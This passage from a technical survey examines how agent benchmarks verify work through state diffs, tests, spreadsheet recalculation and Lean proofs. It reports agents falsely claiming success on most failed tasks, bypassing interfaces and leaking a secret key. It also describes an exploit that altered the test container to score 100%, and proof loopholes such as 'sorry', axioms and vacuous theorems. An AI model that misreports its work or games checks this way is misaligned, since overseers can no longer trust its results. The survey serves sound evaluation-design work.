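Replacing rules with a model can also change which kind of error is more likely. Gupta and Joshi report that on 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based checker had a false-fail rate of 10.4% and no false passes, while a language model had a false-fail rate of 16.2% and a false-pass rate of 33.6%. One compromise is to run the strict check first and send only the failures to a model, as *TableVista* (2026) does for questions about tables. It instructs the model not to accept 20 when the answer is 2 just because one string contains the other.

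### Wrong references and unearned matches

A perfect matcher still gives wrong grades if the reference is wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and annotation errors in 62% of a sample of database-query tasks. A wrong reference fails agents that get the answer right and passes any that repeat the mistake. This lowers the scores of strong agents most, because they get more answers right.

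A matching output also doesn't show how the agent produced it. In logic puzzles that Gupta and Joshi describe, models were supposed to infer a general rule, but the checker tested only the labels they predicted. One model listed labels instead of inferring a rule on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. *ROAM-Bench* therefore checks separately whether the agent observed the required objects and searched the required area. *EmbodiedLab* is stricter and gives no credit for a correct value unless an instrument produced every cited reading during that run.

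### Keeping one right answer

Matching works best when the acceptable outputs are few and known. In the invoice task, any of the three departments could pay the odd cent, so one invoice has three correct allocations. Twenty such invoices have 3²⁰ correct combinations, or about 3.5 billion. A reference that stores only one of these will fail nearly every correct ledger unless the instructions say which department pays the cent. Storing a few alternatives wouldn't help much. The designer could check that the shares add up and differ by at most a cent, but that tests a property of the work rather than matching it against a stored answer.

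The other solution is to narrow the task, for example by stating that the odd cent goes to the department that comes first in the alphabet. Wong and colleagues rewrote vague user requests until each had a definite answer, chose facts that don't change over time, and fixed the columns and often the format of their values. The concert task forbids date ranges. Sun and colleagues reject any task that only a model's opinion could grade, and rework it until a program can check its output.

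Narrowing the task has drawbacks. Real clients often leave such choices to the professional, so a fully specified task no longer tests whether the agent chooses well. Format rules can also lower the performance they are meant to help measure. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues told models to reply with only the final answer, average accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 73.6% to 43.1%, because the models could no longer write out their reasoning first. Wong and colleagues had to leave out specialised research systems because these often returned long reports with several tables instead of the one table requested.

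Some deliverables can't be narrowed this way. Yan and colleagues excluded proofs and open-ended questions from their benchmark. In the note to finance staff, a matcher could check the corrected total and the date of the change. But there are many good ways to explain what went wrong, so comparing the explanation with a stored note would be a poor way to grade it.

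## Checking the state of files, databases and applications

To check that the agent corrected last month's ledger rows and left the other months alone, a verifier needs the state from before and after the run, so the harness saves both. The verifier then tests that the required changes were made and that nothing else changed. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) borrows two terms for these requirements from program specification. The requested result is the postcondition, and the requirement that everything else stay the same is the frame condition.

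### From two snapshots to a verdict

Suppose each snapshot is a copy of the database tables, and every row has a key that never changes. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, a benchmark of 224 tasks on replicas of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar, reduce the two snapshots to a list of differences. A row is added if its key appears only in the final state, deleted if its key appears only in the initial state, and modified if the key appears in both but the contents differ. A verifier can then compute

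pass = R₁ ∧ R₂ ∧ … ∧ Rₘ ∧ ¬F₁ ∧ ¬F₂ ∧ … ∧ ¬Fₙ

Each R is a required condition, each F is a forbidden change, ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The run fails if any required condition is unmet or any forbidden change occurs.

For the ledger, R₁ could be that the shares of every March invoice add up to its total, and F₁ that a row for any other month changed. An agent that also recomputed February would fail, but one that also deleted a supplier's contact details would pass, because neither condition covers that. To prevent this, Pysklo and colleagues require every difference to match an expected change or involve only ignored fields, such as the time of the last update. Each expected change also has a count, so two new messages don't satisfy a requirement for one.

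This closed-world rule makes false passes rarer and false fails more likely, since the task author has to foresee every harmless change. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), which uses the same rule, warns against identifying a permitted row by a field that the task changes. If the rule permits changes to invoices marked "open" and the task is to close them, the rows stop matching the rule once the agent closes them, and the verifier wrongly reports damage.

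The program that compares the snapshots needs testing too. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) injected known damage into every database engine before the experiment and required the program to detect it. To separate permanent losses from recoverable ones, the study ran each engine's own recovery procedure before counting what was still missing.

A pass-or-fail grade doesn't distinguish an agent that did nothing from one that wrecked the ledger. *LegacyWorld* (2026), which tests agents on older business software, lists allowed and forbidden changes for each task, partly because failed attempts can leave lasting changes.

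### Why the agent's report is weaker evidence

Shepard and Salimans (2026) compared what agents reported with what they had done in *AutomationBench*, a benchmark of office workflows across 47 simulated applications. Claude Opus reported success on 72% of the tasks it failed, GPT-5.4 on 84% and Gemini on 91%. Opus 4.7, the best model at the time, completed 9.9% of the tasks. If it also reported success on all of those, about 87% of its success reports were false.

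The screen can also be misleading. In a task from *OfficePrism* (2026), an agent had to turn off a user's automatic email reply. The result looked correct to the user, but the agent had stored the setting as the wrong data type, which only a database check could reveal. *LiveUIBench* (2026) makes the general point that an on-screen acknowledgment proves only that the interface responded.

A state check doesn't depend on how the agent did the task, so it can grade quite different ways of working. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma et al., 2026) used the same checks to compare two of them on 343 desktop tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 73.0% of the tasks by clicking and typing in the applications, and 67.2% from the command line, which took less than a quarter of the time.

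### Four treatments of side effects

*WorkBench* (2024) gives an agent five small databases, including a calendar, an inbox and customer records, and stores one correct final state for each of its 690 tasks. A run passes if the databases end up in that state. The benchmark also counts harmful side effects, such as an email to the wrong person, separately from other failures. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) reports that completion by the best agent had risen from 43% to 97.7%, and that side effects had fallen from 26% of tasks to 1.9%.

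Styles and Miller conclude that the strongest agents now fail almost entirely in harmless ways. Their figures suggest the opposite. Claude Fable 5 failed about 16 tasks and caused side effects in about 13 of them, or four failures in five, while GPT-4 had caused side effects in fewer than half of its failures in 2024. Harm is much rarer because failure is much rarer. (The tasks and answers have been public since 2024, so some of the improvement may also be memorisation.)

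AppWorld uses hand-written tests instead of one stored state. According to *ProST* (2025), it has nine simulated apps and 750 tasks, and its tests examine the final database. In the payment task that Abrich describes, an agent has to request money from each coworker who hasn't paid for a dinner. The tests check which tables changed and whether existing requests are intact, then use the recipient of each new request to match it to an expected share. They don't count the new requests, so a run still passes if a coworker receives the same request twice.

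Abrich found this by adding errors to correct runs of 48 tasks. The tests rejected all 168 runs with missing or wrong work. When he repeated the last write, 39 of 48 runs passed, but in 33 of those the repeat had added no recorded change. The other six were real duplicates, from two groups of similar tasks. With one count check added per group, the tests rejected all six and still accepted the correct runs. He designed the errors after reading the tests, so the results don't show how common such gaps are. But agents do repeat writes. In AppWorld's own baseline experiments, they issued the same payment request twice in 29 failed runs. Three published training methods that use these tests as rewards would give full marks to a run with a duplicate.

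AutomationBench checks for both required and forbidden outcomes. In an example on Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, the agent has to mark a sale to Meridian Corp as won and notify the right team. Three deals have nearly the same name, and the agent has to find the email containing the routing policy. The verifier requires that the right deal is marked as won and that two correct emails were sent, and it forbids notices to three other teams. These prohibitions stop an agent from succeeding by emailing everyone, but they cover only the mistakes the designers anticipated. An agent that sent the right emails and marked all three Meridian deals as won would pass all six published checks.

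A task earns credit only if every check passes. In early December 2026, the best score in each of the benchmark's six business areas ranged from 43% in human resources to 68% in marketing and operations.

Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*, check events during the run as well as at the end. Their benchmark has 1,032 scenarios. Each scenario can have milestones, which are events that must happen, and minefields, which are events that must not. Suppose a user wants to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. The agent has to turn the service on and look up the contact, in either order, and only then send the message. The verifier finds the best match between the milestones and the turns of the run, subject to these constraints on order, and averages how closely they match. The final score is

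score = milestone score × 1 if no minefield was touched, or × 0 otherwise.

Most minefields are in scenarios that the agent can't complete because a tool is missing. GPT-4o had the best average score overall, 73.0, but scored only 42.0 on these scenarios. Mistral-7B scored 76.8 on them but 29.8 overall, because it often failed to call tools at all. An agent can score well on prohibitions by doing nothing, just as it can on refusal rates.

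### Building checks for real applications

Unlike a simulated app, whose designer decides where its data is kept, real desktop software spreads its state over documents, settings, internal databases and memory. A benchmark designer has to find a dependable way to read each.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and collaborators, has 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. It replaces live websites with 31 self-hosted ones, whose state the verifier can read as structured data. The verifier tests the final state against an average of 27 checkpoints per task, in no fixed order. Code checks most of them, and a language-model judge decides the rest, such as whether an edited image meets the visual requirements. The judge accounts for 11.5% of the total score and never more than half of the score for a task.

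To find faults in these checks, a coding agent writes tests for the scoring program, two people complete the task, and several AI agents attempt it. Reviewers look for false passes and false fails. For example, if a task requires the shortest walking route, a verifier that checks only the waypoints will wrongly accept a driving route.

The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks in full and earned 54.8% of the available points. Some failures may be due to problems with the benchmark. GPT-5.5 labelled the runs of four models, and people checked its labels. They found signs that the recorded or scored state didn't match the intended one in 33 to 46 of each model's 108 runs. This loose category includes expired sessions and environment resets, so the counts don't measure how often the grades were wrong, but Scale AI has also criticised the graders.

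OSWorld 2.0 reports side effects separately from completion. For a subset of tasks, it runs eight checks for problems such as leaked credentials, damaged documents, a nearly full disk or weakened security settings. One agent successfully uploaded a project to GitLab but included a secret key stored in one of the project's files. The 20.6% can therefore include tasks that the agent completed unsafely.

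OpenComputer covers 33 desktop applications and 1,000 tasks, and builds its checks before finalising the tasks. For each application, a coding agent writes a program that reads the state through the most reliable channel, such as a browser's debugging interface, LibreOffice's scripting interface or a settings database. The agent then tests the program on the running application. Another agent attempts about 15 fairly easy tasks, and a language-model judge grades each criterion independently. If the judge and the program disagree, the system looks for the cause and repairs the program if the program is at fault.

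In a trial of 450 such runs, 159 had at least one disagreement. Errors in the checks explained 76 of these, and the system repaired 68. In one case, an agent had tagged three photographs correctly in the photo editor darktable, but the checking program marked four of the ten criteria as failed because it looked for the tags in a database file where darktable no longer kept them.

Wei and colleagues also compared the checks with human verdicts on 120 completed runs:

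| Grader | Agreement with people on whole tasks |
|---|---|
| State checks before repair | 85.2% |
| State checks after repair | 94.1% |
| Language-model judge | 79.2% |

The judge read the agent's actions and selected screenshots but couldn't open the files. It could miss, for example, that an agent had typed two words into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent cells. The result therefore doesn't show how well a judge with access to the files would do. The comparison also somewhat favours the state checks, because Wei and colleagues had excluded 17 tasks with criteria that code couldn't reliably check, such as whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connected the right two boxes. Much of the state checks' advantage came from the repairs, which depended on a judge to point out possible errors.

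### What the final state leaves out

A state check can still require one particular format. WorkBench failed charts that showed the correct data because their file names contained a different end date. It also failed agents that copied an email's text exactly as the instructions displayed it, because the instructions showed line-break codes where the stored answer had actual line breaks. Correcting these and other faults raised GPT-4's score from 49% to 57%, a larger difference than the gap between the first and fifth of the 24 models that Styles and Miller tested.

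Evidence can also disappear before the verifier reads it. WorkArena, a benchmark of browser tasks in business software, uses a script in the web page to record whether an agent has changed a form field it should have left alone. Submitting the form loads a new page and erases that record. In Abrich's tests, when the verifier ran only once, after submission, it passed all 36 runs that contained an unrequested entry. Checking after every field caught many of these entries, but not one in a text field that the agent filled in last.

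Some work and some harm leave no trace in the state. WorkBench can't grade a request that only asks for information, because a correct answer changes nothing in its databases. An agent can also read confidential records without altering them. *NetAgentBench* (2026) describes commands that correctly set up a connection between two routers. If an agent runs them again, they briefly silence every interface and may interrupt the connection, even though the final configuration is right both times. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, compares the final database with a stored state in all 507 cases and adds a judge for requirements it can't check in the database.

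A verifier needs the trajectory when the order of events matters. Suppose the financial controller has to approve any change to a closed month. An agent that corrects the ledger and then asks for approval can leave the same rows as one that asked first. Timestamps might show the difference, but a state comparison often ignores them because they vary from run to run. The verifier therefore needs an ordered record of the request, the approval and the change. Milestones can express this order, although Lu and colleagues say that ToolSandbox doesn't yet cover mandatory confirmation. Claw-Eval's service logs can supply such a record. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes WeaveBench's judge as reading action traces and logs alongside the files.

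A state check can sometimes cover how an agent worked, if the designer has the system record it. If the accounting system stores each approval with its time and the change it covers, a program can check that the approval came before the change. Shepard and Salimans make judgment checkable in a similar way, by requiring agents to record a decision in a status field or a score that the verifier can read.

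Checking the steps an agent took can also fail it for harmless choices, as the early web benchmarks did. In the OSWorld 2.0 runs, GPT-5.5 bypassed the visible interface in 27 of 108 tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 45. This category includes forcing programs to close, reusing login credentials, changing system settings and editing an application's data directly. Editing a file directly may be the best method if the user only wants a correct file, but it is a violation if the instructions require every change to go through an approval screen. The verifier needs the trajectory to detect that violation.

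## Running tests on the deliverable

A state check can confirm that last month's ledger rows are right. But the finance department will use the repaired routine on new invoices next month, so the verifier also needs to test the routine itself. A verifier can run tests on anything that turns inputs into outputs, including data pipelines, simulation models and spreadsheets.

Every test needs an input and a way to tell whether the output is right, which software engineers call an oracle. The simplest oracle is an expected output worked out beforehand. A unit test runs one small part of a program, often a single function, and compares its output with the expected one. For a data pipeline, the input might be a short file with one duplicate record and one missing date. For a simulation, it might be a case with an obvious answer, such as a warehouse that receives no orders or deliveries and should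 end the month with the stock it started with.

If the task is to change an existing program, the designer needs tests of the new behaviour, which fail on the old program and pass once the change works. Regression tests pass on the old program and should still pass after the change, so they catch an agent that breaks one function while repairing another.

A property test generates hundreds or thousands of inputs and checks that every output obeys a rule, so it doesn't need an expected output for each input. In the invoice task, the shares must add up to the invoice total. For a pipeline, the rule might be that no customer appears twice, or that a second run on the same data changes nothing.

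### From a bug report to a verdict

In *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, Grosse reported that Django, a Python web framework, accepted usernames that ended in a line break. Django compared each username with the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, meant to allow only letters, digits and a few symbols. The final `$` marks the end of the text, but in Python it also matches just before a closing line break. Grosse suggested replacing `^` and `$` with the stricter `\A` and `\Z`, but the developer who fixed the bug found that `^` already worked correctly and replaced only `$`.

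The fix also changed two tests for Django's username validators, one for the validator that allows only ASCII characters and one for the validator that allows any Unicode letters. In Debian's *test_validators.py*, a later copy of the test file, each test has a list of valid names, such as "jean-marc", and a list of invalid ones, which now includes a name ending in a line break. The test passes only if the validator accepts every valid name and rejects every invalid one.

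Jimenez and colleagues found tasks like this by collecting about 90,000 pull requests and keeping the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then dropped any task in which no test went from failing to passing. The agent receives the issue and the code as it was before the fix, but not the new tests. After the agent finishes, the verifier applies the agent's patch and runs the new tests.

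A patch that uses Grosse's pattern passes, even though it differs from the merged fix. A patch that repairs only the ASCII validator fails the Unicode test, and one that rejects every username handles the line break correctly but fails on "jean-marc".

The Hugging Face copy of the task record lists a third test that should go from failing to passing. It checks the help text for a password rule, which the username fix doesn't touch. The entry is probably a mistake in reading the test logs. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found such mistakes in the records of 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. This one is harmless, since a correct patch should pass the test anyway.

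### What audits of SWE-bench found

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the first large attempt to find tests that unfairly reject alternative solutions. Ninety-three Python developers screened 1,699 tasks, with three developers rating the problems in each task from 0 to 3. OpenAI discarded any task with a problem that at least one developer rated 2 or 3. By this rule, 61.1% of the tasks had tests that might reject a valid solution, and 38.3% had an underspecified issue description. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks in total and drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

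In one discarded type of task, the issue described a scikit-learn function that ignored its `copy` setting. The test required a deprecation warning with the exact wording the developers had agreed on in a later discussion, which the agent couldn't see.

The 61.1% is best read as an upper estimate, because any one of three reviewers could flag a task, and OpenAI says the filter was probably overzealous. Three reviewers who each independently flagged a random 27% of tasks would also produce 61.1%. Still, the filter clearly removed many unfair tasks. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one, and scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so easier tasks don't fully explain the gain.

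The screening was mainly for false fails, whereas Yu and colleagues looked for false passes among patches that agents had already submitted. They had GPT-4o write extra tests for each task, ran these on the agent's patch and the reference patch, and checked by hand any case where the two behaved differently. They found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 tasks. On these 26 tasks, 92 of the 584 patches that had passed the original tests were wrong. In the seaborn task mentioned earlier, for example, one agent's patch removed missing values from each input separately and raised an error if the inputs then had different lengths.

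Twenty-six is a minimum, since the method finds a gap only if some agent's faulty patch passes because of it and one of the new tests exposes the fault. The method also relies on the reference patch, so it can't find a mistake that the agent's patch and the reference patch share.

By early 2026 the best reported score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, and OpenAI examined what was left. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

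| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5% | A pylint test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions |
| Tests cover behaviour the issue doesn't describe | 18.8% | A sympy change fixed three issues, but the task describes only one |
| Other faults | 5.1% | |

OpenAI had picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but it means that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%, are faulty. An agent that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6%, so there was little room to improve on 80.9%.

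The audit also found that models had been trained on the answers. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the issue and the exact fix for the Django username task when given only the task's identifier. Such memorization distorts scores most where the tests are unfair, because a model that has memorized the name `get_annotation` can pass a test that a good engineer would fail. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, advised other developers to do the same, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

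OpenAI withdrew that recommendation within the year. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and when OpenAI audited those tasks too, it estimated that about 30% were broken. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, engineers judged 34.1% of the tasks broken, and a review by AI agents with a human check found 27.4%.

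A test suite can also fail because of flaws in the software that runs it. *Veritas* cites an exploit that scored 100% on both benchmarks without solving any tasks. The verifier ran its tests in a container that the agent's patch could modify, and accepted the results without checking them.

### Inputs that nobody tested

Even a fair, secure suite covers only the inputs in it. Let f be the correct function and x₁, …, xₙ the tested inputs. Now define

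g(x) = f(x) if x is one of x₁, …, xₙ, and g(x) = 0 otherwise.

For any finite test suite, one can write a function that passes every test and is wrong on almost every other input, so passing the suite proves nothing about other inputs. Hidden tests stop an agent from writing such a function on purpose, but an ordinary mistake can also produce code that passes the tests and fails on other inputs.

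Suppose an agent repairs the invoice routine by rounding each share down to a whole cent and, if the total is then short, adding one cent to the first department. The instructions say that leftover cents go to departments in order, one each. The designer has written five tests:

| Invoice | Departments | Correct shares | Old routine | Agent's repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1,000.00 | 3 | €333.34, €333.33, €333.33 | fail | pass |
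| €900.00 | 3 | €300.00 each | pass | pass |
| €100.01 | 2 | €50.01, €50.00 | fail | pass |
| €0.01 | 3 | €0.01, €0.00, €0.00 | fail | pass |
| €250.00 | 1 | €250.00 | pass | pass |

The repair is wrong, but it passes a suite that looks reasonable. Three tests cover the new behaviour and two check for regressions, and they include an invoice too small to split. When €500.00 is split among three departments, rounding down gives each €166.66, which leaves two cents over. The routine adds back only one, so the shares total €499.99. The fault doesn't show up in the tests because the shortfall in all five is at most one cent.

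A property test would find this quickly. With three departments, the shortfall is two cents for a third of all amounts, so the chance that the repair passes on 20 random invoices is (2/3)²⁰, or about 0.03%. The designer needs to check both that the shares add up to the invoice total and that no two shares differ by more than a cent, because a routine that charged the whole invoice to Marketing would pass the first check.

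The choice of inputs also matters. Suppose the agent tries again, this time rounding each share toward zero and then adding cents until the shares reach the total. This works for every positive invoice. But a credit note of −€1,000.00 gives shares that add up to −€999.99, which is already more than the total, so the routine adds nothing and the ledger is a cent off. If the generator produces only positive amounts, no number of tests will reveal the fault.

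Random tests give statistical evidence about inputs like the ones sampled, while covering every input takes a formal proof. If a program is wrong on a share p of such inputs, it passes all n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A thousand tests will almost certainly expose a fault that affects 1% of invoices, but have only about a 10% chance of exposing one that affects one invoice in 10,000.

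### Changing the assumptions in a spreadsheet

A financial model is also a program, with assumptions as its inputs and totals as its outputs. A recalculation test changes an assumption in a copy of the workbook, recomputes the formulas and checks whether the totals update correctly. Suppose Marketing's costs are €12,400 and the agent has to budget for 3% growth, so the correct budget is €12,772. If the verifier changes the growth rate to 5%, the budget should become €13,020. If it stays at €12,772, the agent typed a number where the client needed a formula.

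Comparing cell values would miss a correct number pasted in where a formula belongs. *MBABench* (2026), a benchmark of spreadsheet work in finance, found that ChatGPT Pro and the agents built into Excel tended to paste in numbers, which were usually correct. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) grades most of its tasks by comparing computed cell values with a reference file, so a correct pasted number would match. The original *SpreadsheetBench* (2024) ran each solution on several spreadsheets with the same layout and different values. That tests the agent's editing script on new data, but not whether the finished workbook updates when a user changes an assumption.

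To recalculate a workbook, the verifier needs a spreadsheet engine, because the common Python library openpyxl writes formulas without computing them. The production system in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) recalculates each saved workbook in LibreOffice and then reads the values back. Excel and LibreOffice can evaluate the same formula differently, so testing in the program the client uses is safest.

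The designer also has to know what the new totals should be. *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements* (2026) used trusted spreadsheets to generate test cases, but notes that in practice people usually build a model because they don't already have one. Setting every input to 0 or 1 catches some errors but can't establish that the model is accurate.

Checking properties of the deliverable can partly fill this gap. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses code to check that a company's balance sheet balances, that its segments add up to the total, and that forecast cells contain live formulas. These checks are harder to pass if the verifier changes an assumption first. An agent can make a balance sheet balance by typing in the missing amount, but the two sides will probably no longer match when the verifier halves the revenue.

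*Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-year model in which every monthly figure must be calculated from daily ones. A cost of $100 a day should come to $3,100 in January and $2,800 in February. An agent that divides the year's $36,500 by twelve gets the right annual total but the wrong figure for both months. A test that adds up the days would catch this error. The whole timeline must also depend on a single date cell, so that an analyst can postpone a transaction by changing only that cell. A verifier could test this by changing the date and checking that every period moves with it.

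### Readability and judgment

A workbook can pass all of these tests and still be hard to use. Poeltl and colleagues mention that in 2008 an unclear spreadsheet led Barclays to buy 179 more Lehman Brothers assets than it intended. They found that agents often wrote deeply nested formulas that are hard to audit. They check only 20 of their 129 criteria with fixed rules, including whether the answers are correct, and use a language-model judge for the other 109, such as whether row labels are clear. Software has the same problem. METR's maintainers rejected patches that had passed the tests, and Jimenez and colleagues had already warned in 2023 that generated code was often less complete, efficient or readable than code written by people.

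Tests also can't show whether the assumptions are sensible, since a model recalculates just as well with 30% growth as with 3%. There may be no correct value to test against. Lu, Li and colleagues compared valuations that professional analysts had built independently for the same company. In 14 comparisons between models based on the same year's accounts, the analysts' share prices never came within 10% of each other. Lu, Li and colleagues also graded 24 AI agents on building such models. Every agent did better on mechanical construction than on financial judgment, with a median gap of 26 points. The gap for senior analysts was 3.6 points, so a verifier that tested only the mechanics would make the agents look much closer to senior analysts than they are.

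## Checking formal proofs

Both faulty repairs of the invoice routine passed reasonable tests, then failed on inputs nobody had tried. A formal proof can rule out such failures for every input, but someone must first write the claim to be proved in a language where every symbol has an exact meaning. Most of the work described here uses Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof language, so one file can hold a program, a claim about it and a proof of that claim.

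Suppose the agent rewrites the routine in Lean under the name `split`. The new routine takes an amount in cents and a number of departments, and returns a list of shares. The finance department's requirement becomes:

```lean
theorem shares_sum (total : Int) (n : Nat) (h : 0 < n) :
    (split total n).sum = total
```

The first line introduces the inputs. `total` can be any whole number, positive or negative (`Int`), and `n` any whole number from zero up (`Nat`). The condition `h` excludes zero departments, because an empty list of shares adds up to zero whatever the total. The second line is the claim that the shares add up to the total. A precise statement like this of what a program must satisfy is called a specification.

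### What the checker accepts

In Lean, the proof comes after the statement. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions, the rules of logic or theorems it has already checked. It doesn't matter how the agent found the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proof writing one of the best uses of language models because the kernel rejects any invalid step the agent invents, and the agent can then try again. A reader who trusts the kernel needs to check only the statement and the definitions behind it, however long the proof is. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, has about 13 million lines, most of them machine-written.

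Acceptance covers every input because the proof treats `total` and `n` as symbols. Suppose `split` divides the total by n and rounds down, which gives a quotient q and a remainder r between 0 and n − 1. It then charges q + 1 cents to each of the first r departments and q cents to each of the others. The shares add up to

r(q + 1) + (n − r)q = nq + r = total.

This holds for any amount, including the two on which the earlier repairs failed. When three departments split €500.00, r is 2, so two of them pay an extra cent. For a credit note of −€1,000.00, q is −33,334 and r is again 2, and the shares add up to exactly −€1,000.00.

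A rejected proof is less informative than a failed test, which supplies an input on which the program is wrong. The proof may have been rejected only because the agent hasn't found the right argument for a correct program.

Acceptance also depends on how the harness uses Lean. The word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and a file that contains it still compiles, with a warning. An agent could also declare its claim as an axiom and then cite it. The command `native_decide` relies on Lean's compiler as well as the kernel, and compiler bugs have allowed proofs of false statements. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes another bug, in Lean versions before 4.20.0, that made a search command report success on theorems the kernel had not properly checked. It affected at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write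 Lean proofs. The paper recommends that harnesses use a patched version and list the axioms each proof depends on.

### Proving the wrong statement

The kernel settles whether a proof establishes its statement. It can't settle whether the statement expresses what the client wanted. An agent could hand over this theorem, for example:

```lean
theorem shares_correct (total : Int) (n : Nat) :
    (split total n).sum = (split total n).sum := rfl
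```

The proof, `rfl`, means that the two sides are identical. Lean accepts it for every version of `split`, including the one that loses a cent, so the theorem is useless despite its name.

Other empty statements are harder to spot. Suppose the amounts are natural numbers and the claim is `(split total n).sum - total = 0`, which looks like `shares_sum` rearranged. Natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for them. A routine that rounds every share down and never returns the missing cents would therefore satisfy the claim for every invoice.

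Even the original `shares_sum` is too weak on its own. It also needs the property test's second condition, that no two shares differ by more than a cent. But a routine that always returns a single share, however many departments there are, satisfies both conditions. The designer must also require that there are n shares and that earlier departments never pay less than later ones. For any given total, only one list of n shares meets all four conditions.

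A list of shares that meets all four conditions may still be wrong. For an invoice of €1,000.00, the shares are €333.34, €333.33 and €333.33. For a credit note that cancels this invoice, the conditions require −€333.33, −€333.33 and −€333.34. Marketing, the first department, therefore loses a cent and the third department gains one, although the finance department surely wanted a full credit note to cancel every share. The proof is valid, but nobody thought of this requirement when writing the specification.

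Published benchmarks have the same problem. In *CLEVER*, Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined a task from FVAPPS, an earlier benchmark with machine-written specifications. The task is to find the least money a candidate must spend to win every vote when some voters can be bought and others follow the crowd. A program that always returns 0 satisfies all the theorems, which require that the answer is not negative, that it doesn't exceed the cost of paying everyone, and that it is zero in certain simple cases.

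### Testing a specification against a hidden one

CLEVER has 161 programming problems, and for each one people wrote a complete specification by hand. The agent first reads a description in English and writes its own specification without seeing the reference. It then has to prove in Lean that the two are equivalent:

for every program p, p satisfies the agent's specification on all inputs ⇔ p satisfies the reference on all inputs.

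The agent then writes a program and proves that the program satisfies the reference. A task counts as solved only if Lean accepts both proofs. If an agent specified the election task as loosely as FVAPPS did, it would fail the first proof, because the program that always returns zero satisfies the loose version but not the full one.

Thakur and colleagues also wrote the reference specifications so that they don't give away the answer. A specification can amount to a working program, which a model could copy and prove correct in a line or two, so they used logical conditions that Lean can't simply run. For the task of adding two integers, the specification requires the result minus x minus y to be zero, and the agent has to work out that the result is x + y.

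Writing a specification took an average of 25 minutes and reviewing it took another 15, even though the problems were short exercises. Some took more than an hour. Thakur and colleagues left out a task to compute an MD5 checksum (a kind of file fingerprint), partly because any exact specification would have to describe the computation itself.

In 2025, the models tested on *CLEVER* solved at most one of its 161 problems from start to finish. Writing proofs was a severe bottleneck. On the 189 tasks of *VERINA*, which grades the parts separately, OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6%, sound and complete specifications for 52.3%, and successful proofs for 4.9%. Agents have since improved a great deal. Miranda, Daruru and colleagues (2026), in *VeriBench*, cite a study in which Claude Code, using feedback from Lean, solved nearly all of *CLEVER*. As proofs become easier to obtain, more of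 the difficulty lies in choosing the right statement to prove.

### VeriBench: four checks on one file

CLEVER can require a proof of equivalence because it fixes the function's inputs and output in advance, so both specifications describe the same kind of object. VeriBench leaves these choices to the agent. Each of its 884 tasks starts from a Python file with a short description, a working function and unit tests. The agent must write a Lean file containing its own version of the function, tests, a precondition defining the allowed inputs, theorems about separate properties, and a correctness theorem that combines them. Some tasks also require a second version of the function, written with loops, and a proof that the two versions agree.

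One group of tasks shows why the choice of theorem matters. *VeriBench*, the launch post from Stanford Trustworthy AI Research, describes a function that copies bytes into a buffer (a fixed block of memory). The vulnerable version doesn't check whether the bytes fit, and the safe one does. A theorem that only restates what the function returns wouldn't distinguish the two versions. The reference includes a theorem that if the copy succeeds, the source was at most as long as the buffer. A second theorem is needed alongside it, because a function that always refused to copy would also satisfy the first.

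The verifier applies four kinds of check to the file:

- Type checking gives 1 if Lean accepts the file as well formed and 0 if it doesn't.
- Unit tests appear in the file as small claims, such as `myAdd 1 2 = 3`. A false one stops the file from compiling, so these tests count only through the first check.
- The proof check gives the share of the agent's theorems that contain no placeholder. It gives 0 if the file doesn't compile or states no theorems.
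- A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compares the agent's theorem statements with the reference's and rates their equivalence from 0 to 10. It does this three times, and the median, divided by ten, is the result.

With C for type checking, P for proofs and E for equivalence, the agent's score is the geometric mean

score = (C × P × E)^(1/3).

Miranda and colleagues call this kind of score conjunctive, meaning that every factor has to succeed. If any factor is zero, the score is zero. For OpenAI's Codex, an ordinary average would be 0.45, but the geometric mean is 0.29 because perfect type checking can't make up for poor theorems.

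| System | Files that type-check | Theorems proved | Estimated equivalence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
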